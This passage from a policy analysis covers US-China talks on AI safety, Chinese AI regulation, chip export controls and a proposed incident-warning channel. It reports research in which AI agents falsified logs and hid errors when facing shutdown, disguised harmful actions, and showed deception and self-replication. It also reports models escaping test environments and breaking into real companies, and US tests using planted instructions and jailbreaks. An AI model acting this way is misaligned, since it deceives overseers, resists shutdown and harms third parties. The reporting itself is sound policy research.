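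The same document calls innovation and development the "first priority", and it counts export controls among AI's safety risks. In a passage on supply chains, it accuses unnamed countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. If American negotiators ask to discuss "AI safety risks", their Chinese counterparts may raise export controls.

Guidance can still influence companies. In a state television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said that version 3.0 of the framework was not compulsory but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies. A Chinese company that needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval for its next model has good reason to follow it.

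Regulators have also become more concerned with the actions AI systems take than with the content they produce, according to the Concordia AI annual report that Thorbecke cites. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks.

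A few weeks earlier, TC260 had published a 90-page report on agents that listed 11 threats and proposed eight standards. Most of the threats are mundane, such as leaked data or an agent using a tool without permission. But limits on an agent's permissions and a reliable way to stop it would also help against a model that was trying to escape. Chinese rules are perhaps most likely to address loss of control in this way, because companies need the same limits before customers will trust an agent with their accounts.

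| Document | Force | What it mainly covers | How far it reaches catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, 2021–2023 | Binding | Content | Hardly at all |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Law, but with no new duties | State support and supervision | A general reference to monitoring risk |
| Rules on AI companions, 2026 | Binding | Children and emotional dependence | Not at all |
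| Ethics review measures, 2026 | Binding | Research projects | Possibly, through extra review of high-risk projects |
| Guidelines on agents, 2026 | Guidance | What agents do | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Guidance | AI risks of every kind | Self-replication, loss of control, threats to human survival |

### What Chinese researchers have found

The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, published in July. Concordia's database held more than 700 technical papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025, or about 22 a month. Its earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), put the figure at nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year.

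The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety has clearly risen, but the size of the increase is less meaningful. It depends on how Concordia defines frontier safety, and output can jump from one month to the next. Chinese papers on AI in general may also have multiplied.

Some Chinese researchers have reported troubling behavior in AI agents. Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a state-owned company, gave agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten frontier models tested misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. Better reasoning did not make the models behave better, but it shifted their method from deceiving people to breaking rules openly and justifying it. A team centered on Fudan University found that weaker agents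 did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing.

#### The Shanghai tests

The most systematic work comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a government-supported research institution. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. An accompanying technical report, described in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), examined 18 leading models for seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception of overseers, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between models. The researchers proposed a yellow line that gives early warning of these dangers and a red line that marks a danger developers should not accept.

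The lab found that no model crossed a red line. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication and deception, but no model crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

These results are from mid-2025, and models have become far more capable since. The lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), calls AI safety "a global public good" and says that rapid progress requires frequent reassessment. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic with little reason to flatter a Chinese competitor, thought the lab's results were similar to his own company's.

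But the lab cannot make anyone act on its findings. Paul Triolo, writing in the Asia Society collection, sees little public evidence that the lab can demand models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its results affect whether regulators approve them. The lab also builds frontier models, so it may have to evaluate its competitors' models.

The lab does have influence over standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, with vice-chairs from bodies including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Concordia AI has also joined the group, which makes its reports well informed but means it is describing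 work it takes part in.

China's nearest equivalent to the British and American government institutes that test AI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation pivotal but predicts that it will face "substantial domestic challenges". In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed that the network had government support.

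### What Chinese companies disclose

By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments, up from 17 the previous December. Their promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models and being more open about them. A later version added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not name them. Concordia AI judged the companies' published accounts of how they keep these promises "relatively generic".

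Thorbecke cites the 2026 report's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year. One result with one release was enough to count, so the other five had published none with their releases. They may have run tests without publishing the results, but that does little to reassure a foreign government.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, runs its own AI safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the academy invites companies to register for them. Companies that expect to do badly can therefore choose not to take part.

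There have been signs of change since the summer of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for hacking. The staged release is the most interesting of these, because Z.ai promotes itself as open and gives something up by making users wait.

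American companies disclose more than Chinese ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published policies for severe risks by 2025. Most were American, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and others were from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none were from China. Such a policy typically sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without new protections, and when the company would stop. Shanghai AI Lab's framework covers similar ground, but it is a voluntary guide for developers.

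The American policies also have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The institute also urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development.

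For the same index, the institute sent a survey to nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four that did not answer: Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The industry scored lowest on preventing existential catastrophe. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against such risks, so it probably grades strictly, but it applies the same 37 indicators to every company.

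### How Chinese models perform in tests

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the American government tests that Knight and Singer cite, which compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025. In one test, the centre planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. In another, it made harmful requests directly and used a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's models did far worse than the American ones on both.

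The table sets these results beside the findings of other testers.

| Tester | What it tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, 2025 | DeepSeek models, against planted instructions and jailbreaks | Much weaker safeguards than in American models |
| CAICT, 2025 | Coding models, against requests for help with hacking | Most lacked sufficient safeguards |
| British AI Security Institute, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, inside a closed test environment | The model got around the restrictions |
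| Concordia AI, 2025 | Models from 15 developers, for four kinds of risk | Low risk for GPT and Claude models, mixed results for Chinese ones |

CAICT's result is especially useful because CAICT is a Chinese state body and had no wish to help Washington's case. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the tests. The British result is less informative about China in particular, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests that summer.

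American assessments can go beyond the test results. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to American security, partly because at least seven Chinese developers now make highly capable models. This concern is about power as well as safety, so better safeguards would address only part of it.

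Chinese officials and developers measure safety differently. TC260's Framework 3.0 criticises closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules and users cannot adjust them. Chinese developers add that security teams can inspect open-weight models and use them for defence. They can point to Hugging Face, which used Z.ai's model in July to investigate the break-in because more restricted American models, which would score as safer on a test that counts refusals, had proved less useful.

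This is a fair objection to counting refusals, but it does not explain why a model should obey instructions that an attacker has planted. TC260 also concedes that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy.

#### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI tracks American and Chinese models with a Risk Index, which rises as a model becomes more capable and falls as its safeguards improve. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the year to autumn 2025, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures are based on record highs, which can never fall, so they describe the riskiest models and give little indication of the average.

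A model's country of origin explained only part of the differences in risk. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, then improved, while the biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. Among American models, the loss-of-control risk from xAI's Grok rose sharply.

Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies can train a model to refuse a request for a pathogen, and customers and regulators notice when it doesn't. Teaching a model not to deceive its overseers is harder, and nobody sees a failure until something goes wrong. In August, after launching a new version of its platform, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though the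 new version may account for some of the increase.

Developers in both countries have made little measurable progress on the danger that Chinese regulators describe most vividly. That makes it a more promising subject for an official dialogue than refusals, where American companies are ahead and would mostly be explaining their methods to competitors.

### What Chinese officials put first

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. At such sessions an expert lectures and Xi then sets out policy. Xi called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control, but he said more about self-reliance in chips and software. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Three months later Zheng warned publicly that an AI in charge of its own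 training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He may have told the Politburo something similar, but the Party did not publish his lecture.

In a November 2025 report, CAICT accepted that highly advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low governance priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That was a reasonable position for people who took the risk seriously and thought it distant. It is harder to maintain after the escapes of 2026, which TC260 has since described in an official document. If CAICT's next report leaves the ranking unchanged, low likelihood was probably not the real reason for the ranking.

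Visitors to the Shanghai conference in July came away with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin heard that regulators still understood safety mainly as control of information, and that companies treated it as compliance. He expects proposals about loss of control over AI to make no progress in Beijing, and thinks joint work against hackers and terrorists has better prospects. Triolo saw a "major evolution" in a year, and quotes an AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me".

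Graylin and Triolo can both be right, because they are largely describing different people. Graylin relies on companies and on contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo writes mostly about laboratories and institutes that test models. Framework 3.0, which appeared after both visits, brings the regulators' language closer to Triolo's account but does not change what Graylin heard from the companies.

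China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

Some of the alarm in Beijing is about the United States. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He appears sincere, but fear of American hacking tools could as easily lead China to build its own as to work with others to control them.

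On this evidence, officials put development first, with political control of content close behind and cybersecurity third. Loss of control over AI ranks lower but has risen quickly, and officials now treat it as a real risk. They have not yet required companies to spend much to prevent it.

The clearest evidence that Chinese officials are insincere would be if the Cyberspace Administration, which already checks new models, kept testing them for forbidden content and never for hacking, weapons or escape. That would mean officials have the means to act on their warnings and have chosen not to. It would also count against them if CAICT stopped publishing unflattering results, or if the passages on loss of control disappeared from the framework after the talks with Washington ended.

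The American government would not do well by the same standard. Biden's order required developers to share safety test results, but Trump rescinded it and did not introduce voluntary testing until after Mythos. Domino Theory reports that his administration has also cut staff at the agencies that would do the testing.

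## Whether safety talks can be kept apart from the dispute over chips and models

The two governments openly dispute who may use American chips, whether Chinese companies copy American models, and how much Americans should rely on Chinese models. Since October 2026, China has also been drafting export controls. If these disputes can stop the AI Dialogue, the Dialogue will last only as long as trade relations stay calm. They have not stopped it so far, and China broke off talks with Washington in 2022 and 2024 over Taiwan.

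### What the American chip controls forbid and allow

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and each sale needs an American licence.

Few H200s have reached China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong. That month Beijing told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if they explained why they needed them. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the possible total at under 200,000. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026)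 reports that by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, a tenth of what Washington had allowed each to buy. In November Bessent was still complaining of a "paucity of orders".

For much of the year, Beijing held back H200 sales more than Washington did. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's forum that Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared dependence on American technology. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July decision as a temporary way to ease a shortage while China built its own chips. Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, which would protect the home market for Chinese chipmakers.

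Until November, Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November. Its stated aim was to keep companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

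Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 such chips. That is enough to do research and serve many customers, but far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

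Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, also reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

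| What a Chinese company wants to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's most advanced chips | Forbidden |
| Buy H200 chips | Allowed with an American licence, if Beijing also approves |
| Rent from a data centre abroad that stays below the threshold | Allowed |
| Rent from one that exceeds the threshold | The chips need an American licence; data centres already providing the service have 90 days to get one |
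| Run a shopping or social media recommendation system on rented chips | Exempt from the new rule |

The November rule therefore restricts the arrangement Beijing seemed to like best, in which Chinese companies used American chips abroad and Chinese chipmakers kept the domestic market.

### Copying and open-weight models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. A developer asks the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to respond the same way. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American companies object when competitors distill theirs.

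In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported further "industrial-scale" attempts in October and stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that drew out the model's reasoning. As of mid-October, the US government had not placed any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over these charges. The list is a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to listed companies.

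China denies that its companies owe their progress to copying. On 20 October a Commerce Ministry spokesperson credited "long-term commitment to basic research and sustained investment in innovation", as quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The spokesperson was answering a related charge, made when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies a day earlier. The companies were connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months on the remaining charges, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

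Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, which come from its own records, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. But the Chinese reply does not rebut the charge, since a company can both do original research and copy a competitor.

The quarrel could hinder the exchange on testing that Bessent hopes for. A safety tester also puts thousands of questions to a model and studies the answers. A company that thinks Chinese laboratories have copied its models this way will hesitate to give Chinese testers access, even though a test needs far fewer than 16 million exchanges.

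American officials also complain that too many Americans use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting the models because they were cheap and easy to customise, and that removing them later would take years. The chairs wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

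The US Department of Homeland Security has already ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as well as other companies' products built on them. The order excludes national security systems and lets agencies ask for exceptions. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the order's original date as 24 July, two months before Xi came to Washington, but the government did not publish it until 20 October. Officials may have wanted to avoid a row before the visit, or the paperwork may have been slow.

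Safety talks could help fix the weak safeguards that American testers found in DeepSeek's models. But the talks would not reduce American dependence on Chinese models, and might increase it, because American companies would have one less reason to avoid those models if they were safer.

### China's own controls

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely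 exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The list is still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final version takes effect.

Beijing has long called American export controls an abuse of national security, so the draft makes that complaint harder to sustain. It also gives China something to bargain with, because American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models and Beijing could make future ones harder to get. Doing so would hurt the Chinese developers who depend on wide adoption. By coincidence, the American rule of November moved in the opposite direction on models, formally withdrawing a Biden-era system that would have controlled exports of some models' trained parameters. Washington had said in 2025 that it would not enforce that system.

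Under the draft, the developer of a restricted Chinese model might need an export licence before an American institute could test the model's safety on the institute's own servers. Officials who want such tests would have to write an exception for them.

### "Chips for safety"

The most direct way to link safety talks to the chip dispute would be a deal that Singer calls "chips for safety." The United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024.

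The case for such a deal is that it could secure promises that rivalry otherwise rules out. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country loses 1.5 if both keep the safeguards on their models, but only 1 if it drops its own while the other keeps them. If the United States keeps its safeguards, China therefore needs a concession worth more than 0.5 to do the same. The United States loses 1.5 when both keep their safeguards and 3 when neither does, so it could concede anything worth less than 1.5 and still be better off. Any concession worth between 0.5 and 1.5 would suit both.

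The calculation works only if the reward stops when China stops guarding. Renting computing power to Chinese companies would be a better reward than selling them chips, because Washington can have a data centre cut off a customer but cannot take back a chip after delivery. The November rule moves away from renting, although its licences could in principle carry safety conditions.

Singer objects that managing extreme risks is already in both countries' interest. If he is right, the United States would be rewarding China for protecting itself, and Beijing would learn to hold back on safety until it got something in return. He also blames the failure in Geneva partly on the Chinese delegation's focus on getting the controls lifted. Another objection is that more computing power would let Chinese companies build more dangerous models. The United States would lose part of its lead immediately,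 before it could find out whether the safeguards were real.

The events of September support Singer. Greer said that the New York talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China still agreed to the AI Dialogue and the incident channel within days. Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s also suggests that looser limits on sales would matter less to it than many Americans assume. But China gave up very little in September. A promise to delay a model, or to let foreigners test it, would be a larger concession, and Beijing might well ask for something in return.

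Washington could also offer something other than chips. Paul Triolo suggests in DigiChina's forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI, so that Chinese engineers could repair infrastructure before attackers reached it. Lee writes in the same forum that Beijing fears American companies will build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Help with that problem would be more closely related to safety than chips are and would give China less general computing power, but it would still show a rival where software is weak.

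### Talks that China has broken off

China has several times stopped talks on a shared problem because of a dispute about something else.

| Talks | Why China stopped them | What restored contact |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Biden and Xi's meeting in Bali, November 2022 |
| Counter-narcotics | The same visit | Biden and Xi's meeting near San Francisco, November 2023, and an American concession |
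| Nuclear arms control | American arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | The formal talks did not resume under Biden |

On 5 August 2022, three days after Pelosi landed in Taipei, China's Foreign Ministry responded by cancelling or suspending three sets of military talks, the climate talks, and cooperation on narcotics, other cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. The climate talks were the first to resume, after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November.

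Work against narcotics took a year longer to resume, although Americans were dying in large numbers from fentanyl made with Chinese chemicals. Beijing complained that in 2020 the United States had put a Chinese police forensic institute on the Entity List over alleged abuses in Xinjiang. When Biden and Xi agreed to restart the work in November 2023, Washington took the institute off the list. A joint working group met in January 2024, and later that year China imposed controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl.

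This is the closest precedent for trading chips for safety cooperation. The United States loosened an export restriction on one police laboratory, and China resumed cooperation that led to new rules. But that was a much smaller concession than advanced chips would be, and American critics could fairly say that Beijing had demanded it in return for something China had been doing before. American officials could also check for themselves whether China had listed the chemicals, so they didn't have to rely on trust.

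The nuclear talks were the most fragile. Officials had met once, in November 2023, for the first such consultation in almost five years. In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry said it would hold off on a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Biden and Xi still made their one-sentence Lima pledge on nuclear weapons four months later, but it was a poor substitute for the detailed work their officials would have done.

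All three breaks were over Taiwan. Washington also tightened chip controls sharply in those years, but that did not cause a break. The first broad controls came in October 2022, and five weeks later Xi agreed in Bali to resume the climate talks. Washington strengthened the controls in October 2023, and within a month Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars on the day those talks took place in Geneva.

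China has usually retaliated against technology controls through trade. After the United States extended its controls in September 2025 to companies owned by blacklisted firms, China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronics. Trump threatened to call off his meeting with Xi, but the two leaders met in Busan in October and suspended both measures for a year. In DigiChina's forum, Triolo describes the Busan pledge as a promise to avoid steps the other side would see as major escalations, especially chip and rare-earth controls.

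This record suggests that a large arms sale to Taiwan is a bigger threat to the AI Dialogue than another chip rule. But it covers only a few cases, and the dialogue is organised differently from those earlier talks. Separate officials handled climate, narcotics and arms control, whereas the people discussing AI now also negotiate tariffs and rare earths, so a walkout over trade would stop the AI talks too.

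### The Shenzhen meeting

The latest test came in November, when Washington announced the limits on renting chips on the day Trump left for Asia. They took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called them "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said they departed from what the two leaders had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on them but also asked for "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The meeting went ahead, and Bessent returned with Xi's reported agreement on military AI.

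Both leaders had reasons to keep the meeting calm whatever they thought about AI, because Xi was hosting APEC and the tariff truce was close to expiring. American officials said beforehand that Trump would not bring up Nvidia and that the talks would focus on carrying out last year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). If the leaders avoided the dispute over chips, their meeting provides little evidence about whether cooperation would survive it.

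The rule's timing probably had more to do with Washington than with Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over his ties to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Congress was asking why the Commerce Department had not acted sooner. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer this criticism. Beijing may have understood this and decided the rule was not aimed at the summit.

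The affair also gives some support to the sceptics' worry that good relations hold Washington back. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it" (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating the company since 2024. If Trump was right, officials had been containing the dispute over chips, which is why it had not damaged the relationship.

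Bessent's position makes it even harder to separate the two subjects. In an unusual statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, therefore also helped write the latest chip controls. Bessent can keep chips off the agenda, as Greer said the Americans had done in September, but his Chinese counterparts know he could put them back.

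The Shenzhen summit is thus weak evidence that safety talks can survive the dispute, and fairly good evidence that both leaders wanted a quiet summit. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement of 20 October is stronger evidence that the talks can survive. In it, the ministry condemned the DeepSeek order and the sanctions over trade secrets, but also asked Washington to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". No summit was due for another month, and the ministry could have threatened the dialogue or not mentioned it. Beijing may have wanted to keep the talks partly to complain about the restrictions, but that would still be a reason to keep attending.

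Safety talks will face a harder test in 2027. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip limits and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. Under the rule, data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until about 17 February to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". By then the G20 summit in Miami will be over, and the tariff truce will have expired unless the two governments extend it. If Chinese officials still send technical experts to an AI meeting after their companies start losing access to those chips, they will have kept safety apart from the dispute even when it was inconvenient.

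## Which agreements could work without trust

Governments that distrust each other can keep an agreement if neither gains by breaking it, or if each can see what the other is doing. Of the measures experts have proposed for the AI Dialogue, incident warnings come closest to meeting these conditions, and limits on model training are furthest from meeting them.

| Measure | What the two sides would exchange | Who would probably run it | How a breach would show |
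|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Notice that a model has entered a foreign system | Cybersecurity officials | The victim finds an intrusion that nobody reported |
| Signs of misuse | Patterns in how criminals use models | AI companies and police | Rarely, since a government may have nothing to report |
| Testing methods | Ways of designing and judging tests | Government test centres and state-backed laboratories | A method fails when the other side tries it |
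| AI safety in parallel | Accounts of each country's own rules | Regulators | There is no promise to break |
| Human control of weapons | Pledges, and later agreed red lines | Presidents and armed forces | Perhaps only in a crisis |
| Limits on training | Records of chips and training runs | Inspectors | Chip records, electricity use, whistleblowers |

### Incident warnings

A promise to warn the other government does not limit what a company may build, and the government giving the warning decides what to reveal. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that a channel for reporting incidents could work without "strategic mutual trust". He wants it to have named departments, reporting rules and emergency procedures. Xiao would start with contact points in the relevant agencies and develop a fuller crisis mechanism later.

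Suppose an American company tests a new model's hacking ability by telling it to attack an imaginary business on a closed network, but an engineer has left an internet connection open. The model finds a real payments company in Hangzhou, takes over two employees' accounts and copies a customer database. The American company discovers this in its logs six hours later, before anyone in Hangzhou has noticed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that American models under test did break into real companies in 2026, and that OpenAI said one also entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.

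The two governments have not published the threshold that determines whether an incident warrants a call to Beijing. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents. A break-in at one payments company might not meet either description. EconoTimes summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice.

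A threshold based on damage would be hard to apply, because nobody knows the damage in the first hours. The developer can find out much sooner whether its model left the test and entered a computer in China. A rule based on those two facts would trigger more warnings, some of them trivial, but officials could decide quickly whether to send one.

The company would have to tell its own government first. It might hesitate, because breaking into a computer is a crime in both countries and its lawyers could see the call as a confession. Lim and Kok point out that the plan does not yet involve private companies.

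It is also unclear who in Washington would contact Beijing. The Treasury leads the talks but does not defend computer networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does and could discuss the technical details. The National Security Agency might know more about the intrusion, but it also spies on China, so Beijing would put little trust in its reassurances. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, would be a natural recipient. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel.

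A useful first message would give the time of the break-in, the internet addresses the model used, the accounts it took over and what the American company had done to stop it. The Chinese company could check these details against its own records and lock the model out. The software flaw that let the model in is riskier to share. The victim needs to know about it, but American banks may use the same software, and Chinese hackers could exploit the flaw before anyone repaired it. The Americans could send the other details at once and describe the flaw when a repair was ready.

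Although Beijing might still suspect that an early warning was a cover story for spying, undetected spies would seldom send one, because they would lose their access by revealing it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially see an 80 percent chance that such an intrusion is deliberate. They expect Washington to send an early, detailed warning after 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks. Because a warning is 12 times as likely after an accident, receiving one would change the odds from four to one in favour of an attack to three to one in favour of an accident. If Washington says nothing until Chinese engineers find the intruder, its explanation would be almost no evidence of an accident, since it would say the same thing after an attack.

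The governments also have not settled what should happen after a warning. Beijing might demand the model's logs, or publish the message as proof of American recklessness. After either response, the next company would probably keep quiet. Both governments could promise to keep warnings confidential and to reply within a fixed time. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit, reports that Xi asked for more communication on AI's safety risks but does not mention the channel.

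#### Earlier hotlines

The channel would also be of little use if Beijing did not answer. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon asked the same day for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its Defence Ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talking.

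Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, even though a direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998.

China considered itself the injured party both times, as it would in the Hangzhou example. Its officials may not want to speak to Washington until their leaders have settled on a position, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. A written message would suit these habits better than a call, since officials can read it and pass it to engineers without agreeing to talk.

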